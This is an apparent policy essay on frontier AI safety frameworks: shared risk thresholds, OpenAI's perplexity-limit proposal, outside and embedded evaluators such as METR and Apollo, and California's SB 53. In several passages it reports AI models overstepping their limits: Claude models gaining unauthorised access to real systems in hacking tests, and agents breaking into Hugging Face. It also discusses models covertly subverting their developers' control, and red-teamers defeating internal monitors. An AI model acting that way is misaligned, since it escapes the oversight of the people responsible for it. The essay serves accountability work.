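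Their example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Nearly all the inputs are their own illustrative estimates. They assume that, without AI, large companies face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year and that half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that the model leads to 10 percent more attempts and that 60 percent of the extra 5,000 succeed, which adds $12 billion.

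That calculation counts only the extra attempts, so it assumes that existing attackers do no better with AI than before. If the model raised everyone's success rate to 60 percent, 55,000 attempts would cause $132 billion of harm, which is $32 billion more than the original $100 billion. The formula allows either assumption, so two auditors with the same test results could reach answers that differ by a factor of almost three.

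The paper repeats the calculation for ten kinds of attack. The baseline figures add up to $500 billion because the researchers chose them to match an outside estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small businesses | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
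| Attacks on hardened targets, suppliers, infrastructure and whole countries | $90 billion | About $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Most of the added harm comes from ordinary crime. Defenders can also use AI against it, but the calculation leaves out any benefit from this. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the harm in the first row, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

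The next table applies the release factors. Its last column shows how the result changes if cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year instead of $500 billion.

| Type of release | Release factor | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
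| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below that threshold, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public access gives them (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single incident, while the table adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

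The release factors are the weakest part of the method. They determine whether restricting a model to vetted customers is safe enough, yet the researchers cite no measurements for them. If vetting and monitoring let through a little over three times as much misuse as the researchers assume, the $0.32 billion figure would rise above $1 billion. Checking this assumption would take data on how often fake customers pass vetting, how often jailbreaks work and how often criminals take over real accounts. Companies hold much of that data, and some of it may not exist. The researchers therefore treat 1.5 percent as a target for auditors and don't claim that any company has met it.

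The 60 percent success rate is also uncertain. It comes from a simulated attack, and when the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each stage of a real attack, they got 8.4 percent. They report the conflict without resolving it. With the lower rate, the $18 billion for attacks on large companies would fall to about $2.5 billion.

### A usable but uncertain floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues don't derive their cyber floor from the dollar figures. With the same inputs, a model that could never complete an attack on a corporate network would still add about $50 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing and fraud. A $1 billion limit wouldn't distinguish that model from Mythos Preview, because both would exceed it.

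They instead use a test on a simulated corporate network, known as TLO, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model reaches the floor if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The testers must fix the software tools, the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance, because models get further with more computing power.

In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on a smaller budget. The first complete attacks came in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require any precautions the company took with the stronger model. The proposed floor would have required both companies to act.

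The researchers require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, one success in any number of trials is enough to meet this requirement, because it shows that the true rate is above zero. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would reach the floor in about 40 percent of ten-trial tests and 87 percent of forty-trial tests. A company that wanted its model to stay below the floor would run few trials, so someone else should set the number of trials.

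The common minimum is probably now too low to distinguish between the leading models. The attacks on hardened software that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical appear to go well beyond it. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find unknown flaws or break into hardened targets by themselves, but they don't set passing scores for those levels. They also concede that nobody can yet harmonize thresholds at OpenAI's Critical level, which its rivals lack.

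### Too little evidence for a biological floor

The three companies' wording is most similar for biological weapons, but a shared measurement is also furthest away in that area. In cybercrime, researchers can correct a bad estimate using records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no data for the formula. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the harm per success is hypothetical.

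Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. A model's effect depends heavily on which stage it helps with. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting through the planning stage and a 2 percent chance of getting through a practical one. Help that made planning certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance by 1.25, while help that raised the chance at the practical stage to 10 percent would multiply it by five.

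Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and models already score near the maximum on some of them. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering a whole project. Participants who had Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without it, and those who had Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Other companies can't repeat the trials.

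The researchers therefore describe a possible common minimum without claiming that anyone could apply it. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. A company would have to act if, for example, the chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the results, with the gain coming from the practical stages. No one has published the estimates this requires. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the problem for the EU.

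Even that minimum would leave out some smaller harms that California's definition covers. The companies wrote their thresholds with mass casualties in mind, whereas California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### A speed limit for automated AI research

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues don't estimate expected harm. They measure how fast AI is improving, in three steps:

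1. Measure progress with the ECI, an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks.
2. Calculate the normal rate of progress over a fixed period, such as 2024.
3. Compare the company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier, and work out how fast the score rose.

A company crosses the common minimum if its models improve at least five times as fast as normal for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold, and the researchers argue that it roughly matches Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold describes a doubled rate of progress for a year, which yields one extra year of progress. Five times the normal rate for three months also yields one extra year, because 15 months of progress happen in three. The two match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three.

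The paper tests the rule on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the normal rate of 16.4, so the model did not cross the threshold.

Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, which makes it a great improvement on the phrase "substantially accelerating". But the floor is very permissive because it is built from the least demanding of the companies' existing rules. A company that progressed at four times the normal pace for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold, provided automation was a plausible cause, but would never reach the floor.

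A company could also stay below the floor by delaying a release. Suppose its new model scores 30 points more than one it released 120 days earlier, a gain of about 5.6 times the normal rate. If it holds the model back for another 30 days, the rate falls to about 4.5 times normal, even though the company already had the model. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest that outside auditors may need to see models before release. The test also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computing power. The researchers reply that unusually fast progress may deserve stronger precautions whatever its cause.

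### Convergence through industry and standards bodies

The companies have themselves been looking for common ground through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes what its members already shared. Six members had frameworks in June 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and each covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously in dangerous ways.

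The taxonomy also separates two kinds of threshold that companies often conflate. The first is the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The second is the point at which a company may deploy the model or keep training it once the safeguards are in place. A common standard would need both thresholds, because two companies might agree that a model is dangerous but disagree about whether it is safe enough to deploy.

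The forum doesn't put a number on either threshold. Its members also disagree about whether to judge a model against a fixed date or against what rivals have already released. The forum acknowledges that comparing models with rivals' releases can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. It suggests each developer could promise to be at least as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to do the same. That would discourage a company from being the first to cut its safeguards, but the baseline could still fall if a developer outside the arrangement cut its own.

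Formal standards are more rigorous. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared five companies' frameworks with risk-management standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. It found that the frameworks rarely connect a capability threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm. It is therefore unclear whether a company's top level for cyberattacks represents the same risk as its top level for biology.

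Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A regulator can apply that limit to both a new engine and a new wing, because both contribute to the same total. AI has no similar record of operating hours and accidents to estimate a rate from, and the general standards don't set a numerical limit for AI. An organisation following them defines how it will measure likelihood and consequences. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future AI standards also require the organisation to justify its criteria. A company following such a standard would still choose its own limit.

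The standards could also include practices from the frameworks. Some companies run a simple early test and investigate further only if the result is worrying, an approach that general risk standards rarely cover. The standards also seldom include stress-testing by outsiders, which some frameworks provide for.

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a common outline but doesn't by itself produce common thresholds. For example, OpenAI's compliance framework sets out risk tiers, while xAI's doesn't. Anterola and colleagues mention the Code only as one possible way to enforce a shared minimum in future.

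### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has asked for common rules several times. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and a mechanism for aligning national and international standards. OpenAI has also said shared standards should cover when development should slow or stop.

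The idea of a common minimum became more specific in November, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to use perplexity as its common measure. A week later, Altman and Brockman endorsed this measure in the OpenAI post that proposed shared limits. They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

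Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

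The measure appeals to developers because they can calculate it before a model has learnt to use tools or follow instructions. It changes smoothly as models improve, so a company could anticipate reaching a limit and prepare for it. With a capture-the-flag test, the company might have no warning before a model suddenly started passing.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve but pointed out that each developer tests its models on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. A loss of 0.8 at OpenAI might correspond to 0.7 or 0.9 at Anthropic. A neutral body could solve part of this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text. It would also have to adjust for the different ways models divide text into tokens.

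A shared test would not resolve Kaplan's other objection, which is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If companies agreed to limit pretraining alone, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warned "may be a more dangerous path". Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which The Rupture Brief notes was missing from OpenAI's proposals.

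The first limit is the most important number in OpenAI's proposal, but as Constantin reported, the post doesn't specify it and leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A limit that moves only after a company has proved its safeguards would still constrain that company, so the education-technology writer Stephen Downes was too dismissive when he called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". But the companies would need to agree on what counts as proof, and OpenAI asks only for a demonstration that "sufficient safeguards are in place". The Preparedness Framework already has much the same gap.

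The table compares the five routes.

| Route | Who would set the number | Who would measure | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues | Researchers propose it, and a regulator or standards body would have to adopt it | Outside testers using a fixed procedure | The biological floor, higher cyber levels and enforcement |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each company | Each company | Whether to compare a model with a fixed date or with its rivals |
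| ISO and IEC standards | Each company, with reasons | Mainly each company | How to express AI risks as likelihood and severity |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company | Mainly each company | Whether companies' tiers represent the same level of risk |
| OpenAI's proposal | The companies by agreement, with a say for society | Each company, unless they adopt a shared test | The first limit, the checker and the penalty |

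Only the proposal from Anterola and colleagues includes numbers that an outsider could apply today, but the group cannot make anyone use them.

### The danger of settling on a poor measure

A standard set too early could commit everyone to a bad test. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from 2024, might have looked like a sensible choice that year, but leading models now solve about 93 percent of it. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so a standard based on Cybench in 2024 would not be due for review until 2029.

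A poor measure can also do harm by changing what companies do. Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning illustrates this, because a limit on one stage of training would reward companies for moving the work to another. A regulator who relied on the agreed score might be slow to notice the shift.

Waiting for a perfect measure also has a drawback. In April 2026, two companies had models that could complete the same simulated attack, but only one had promised to do anything about it. Even a crude shared test would have exposed that difference and required both companies to respond.

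A standard could reduce the danger by fixing the procedure for choosing tests but allowing the tests to be replaced. Epoch AI's index already works roughly this way, because its maintainers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. A new test could quietly raise or lower the floor, as a company can by amending its framework. Testers could guard against this by running the old and new tests on the same models before switching and publishing both results. If a model reached the floor on the old test but not on the new one, whoever maintained the standard would have to explain why.

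## Checking whether companies follow their frameworks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises. It covers eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onward, and breaks them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The answers came from what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, so leaks and press reports did not count.

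The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. That commitment had three questions, and the 16 companies together earned about eight of the 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero on this commitment.

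These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero because it didn't want to describe its defences to thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. But the scores show how little an outsider could confirm well over a year after most companies had signed. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and included no means of monitoring. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they have done to keep it.

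### Lapses Anthropic has admitted

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its voluntary policy and admitted two problems with its tests besides the three-day delay and the missing safety margin.

Some of Anthropic's tests had lacked basic elicitation, the techniques that draw out a model's best performance. These include letting the model reason step by step before it answers, and giving it several attempts and counting the best. Without them, a test can greatly understate what a model can do. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

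Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with ones it considered better, without amending the policy. The policy was ambiguous about whether this change required an amendment.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had made its models much more dangerous, which is probably right for the models of 2024. But Anthropic itself investigated the lapses, decided how serious they were and rewrote the rules, and no outsider had to agree. The two lessons it drew were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to keep better track of its own compliance.

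Anthropic made more worrying admissions in its August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz lists a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. A security-minded commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Because its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons had relied on this partly missing safeguard, Anthropic revised the rating upward.

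Few of these lapses would clearly breach Anthropic's current policy, because the policy's firmest commitments are to publish reports. By that standard, Anthropic kept its word when it disclosed the lapses.

### Late and missing reports

Outsiders can most easily catch a company breaking a promise when it has a deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, Google's name for a system card, until about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental and the documentation would come with the full release. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

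Google and its critics agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether an experimental version counts as a release. The critics had the better argument, since a dangerous model can do harm whatever its maker calls it, but the Seoul text had not settled the question.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It took six. After it released Grok 4 without a system card in July, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not publish a model card until August, so for about six weeks the public had only his word for it.

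### What each level of access allows

Anyone can read a system card and see whether the company published it on time and tested for the risks in its framework. But the company chooses which evidence to include, and a reader can't tell what it left out.

An outsider who can use the released model can gather independent evidence, for instance by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions. Some organisations get access before release. OpenAI has supported outside testing at this stage since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including deception, hacking and laboratory planning. These tests have limits. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had redacted some details from its public evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions, and that METR had not intended the evaluation as a "robust formal oversight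 artifact".

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone reveals little about those procedures.

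To check whether a company follows its framework, an outsider needs internal documents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined companies rather than individual models. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI inside the company. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases. The participants approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

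An outsider can also attack a safeguard directly and find weaknesses that no reader of a system card could. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI with similar results.

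### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both redacted and unredacted drafts, and it broadly agreed that the risk was low.

METR was less satisfied in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR then updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR had apparently persuaded the company to revise its case, despite having no formal power.

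The next review covered a longer and more elaborate argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, the company's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. This structure lets a reviewer reject one claim and see how much the case then depends on the others.

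Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they thought it was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

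The reason a model is safe matters more than its rating. If the model is well aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too. But when a model is safe because it can't do much damage, each gain in capability removes some of that protection. So Anthropic could be right about July's models and still lack a good argument that the next ones are safe.

The review also shows that redactions can leave even careful outsiders too reassured. Anthropic had removed some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

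Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and a few points of method in response to the company's comments. That speaks well of Anthropic, but a company that allows a mildly critical review to be published could still veto a damning one.

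METR had far more access for its next review, which covered automated research and appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from July's models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic doesn't have to accept METR's view, but if METR meant the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy, it was questioning the judgement that determines whether outside review is compulsory.

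Outside review can have an effect before the reviewer reports any findings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material to share with METR in August discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

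### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on every leading company to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

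Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Sizov's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

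OpenAI announced its own programme a month later with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The table compares the arrangements.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Models, safety practices, risks and incidents | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
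| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
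| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs, and at least one of them says it lacks the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

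Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to interview employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

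The approval rule could greatly affect what the public learns. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, perhaps in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The public would then know that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

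#### Redactions and delays

Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Transluce controls its own text when it assesses OpenAI, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. This category is very broad, since nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's agreement doesn't allow OpenAI to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

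The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the technical details of its unreleased models secret, but the ban also covers the findings. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public would have no way to know whether action was needed.

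The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to request delays before publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it. But Astra went from OpenAI's first warning to public release in less than four weeks, so even a month's delay could keep a finding secret until customers were already using the model.

#### Pay, staff and who can end the arrangement

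Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire has closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

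An evaluator can be financially independent of a company and still be too close to it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because, as METR has acknowledged, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from an audit.

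METR has twice told Anthropic that the company's reports did not adequately support their conclusions, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR will be lenient. A stronger objection, from Gyges, is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and the banks can't remove them.

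OpenAI's assessors are in a similar position. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can reject someone over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. It also decides whether Transluce may see more than they first agreed. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

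Embedded teams also create a security risk for their hosts. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Now that its staff work inside two leading developers, attackers have more reason to try again, and the companies have a legitimate reason to restrict some of what those staff can take away.

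### Employees who report problems

A company's own employees know more about it than any visiting assessor, and they can notice a skipped test without anyone first defining the scope of an assessment.

In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its voluntary policy. Employees can now ask informally about a possible breach before deciding whether to report it, and the company has published the procedure and its rules against retaliation. As at OpenAI, these reports go to other people at the company, so an employee who thinks its leaders are the problem may prefer to report to someone outside it, which some whistleblowers can do with legal protection.

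OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how risky it can be for employees to talk to outsiders. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

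The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important about safety. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who notices a missing safeguard now has to wonder whether they could be fired for mentioning it to an assessor. The advance approval requirement that OpenAI announced five weeks later at least makes it clearer who may talk, but it also gives everyone not on the list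 a reason to keep quiet.

### What a reviewer can check when the standard is vague

Even a reviewer with complete access needs a standard to check the company's conduct against. At OpenAI, a reviewer could establish whether the tests described in a Safeguards Report took place, but couldn't establish in the same way whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Wording caused a similar problem in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model.

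Even when a standard is vague, a reviewer can usefully report that the company ignored evidence, left out an obvious test or reached a conclusion its data didn't support. METR reported the last of these problems in May 2026. But such a review is a second opinion, and the company can disagree with it without breaking any promise.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and a company would gain less by inviting a friendly evaluator.

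Her approach suits a field that has no settled methods for measuring the danger. It also depends heavily on what companies allow evaluators to publish. METR based its low opinion of Anthropic's monitoring partly on examples the public couldn't see, so other scientists had to trust its judgement.

Apollo Research is more optimistic about verification, provided that companies make more precise claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where it will examine claims including that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single clear transcript could disprove that claim, so it is much easier to test than a claim that the risk is low.

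The hard part is finding a transcript that contains an incident. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July occurred in a set of about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing at least one incident. A 95 percent chance would have required reading about 89,000 transcripts.

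Reviewers need software to search a company's transcripts for misconduct by its models, and they have to know that the company has handed over every relevant transcript. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude read those. Claude was therefore looking for misconduct by other versions of itself, though a company has obvious reasons to use its own model for this. An outside reviewer could run the same search with a different company's model and compare the results.

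## Making a self-written framework legally enforceable

An outside reviewer that catches a company breaking its framework can publish the finding, within any limits it has agreed with the company, but can't fine the company. In California, the attorney general can ask a court to impose a fine. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" make the company's own promises legally binding, though the law doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach.

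### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework. Smaller developers must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on fines covers only large developers, so a start-up that trained a huge model with investors' money could ignore these duties without being fined under the act.

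The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. California Assembly staff wrote that an earlier version did "not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessment by writing "we consult outside experts where we consider it useful".

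Suppose Heron's developer has put its promise of four weeks of outside red-teaming into this framework. When it releases Heron, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played, which it can do in a system card. If the red team never started work, the company has failed to comply with its framework. If the company says in the system card that the test took place, it has also broken a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements.

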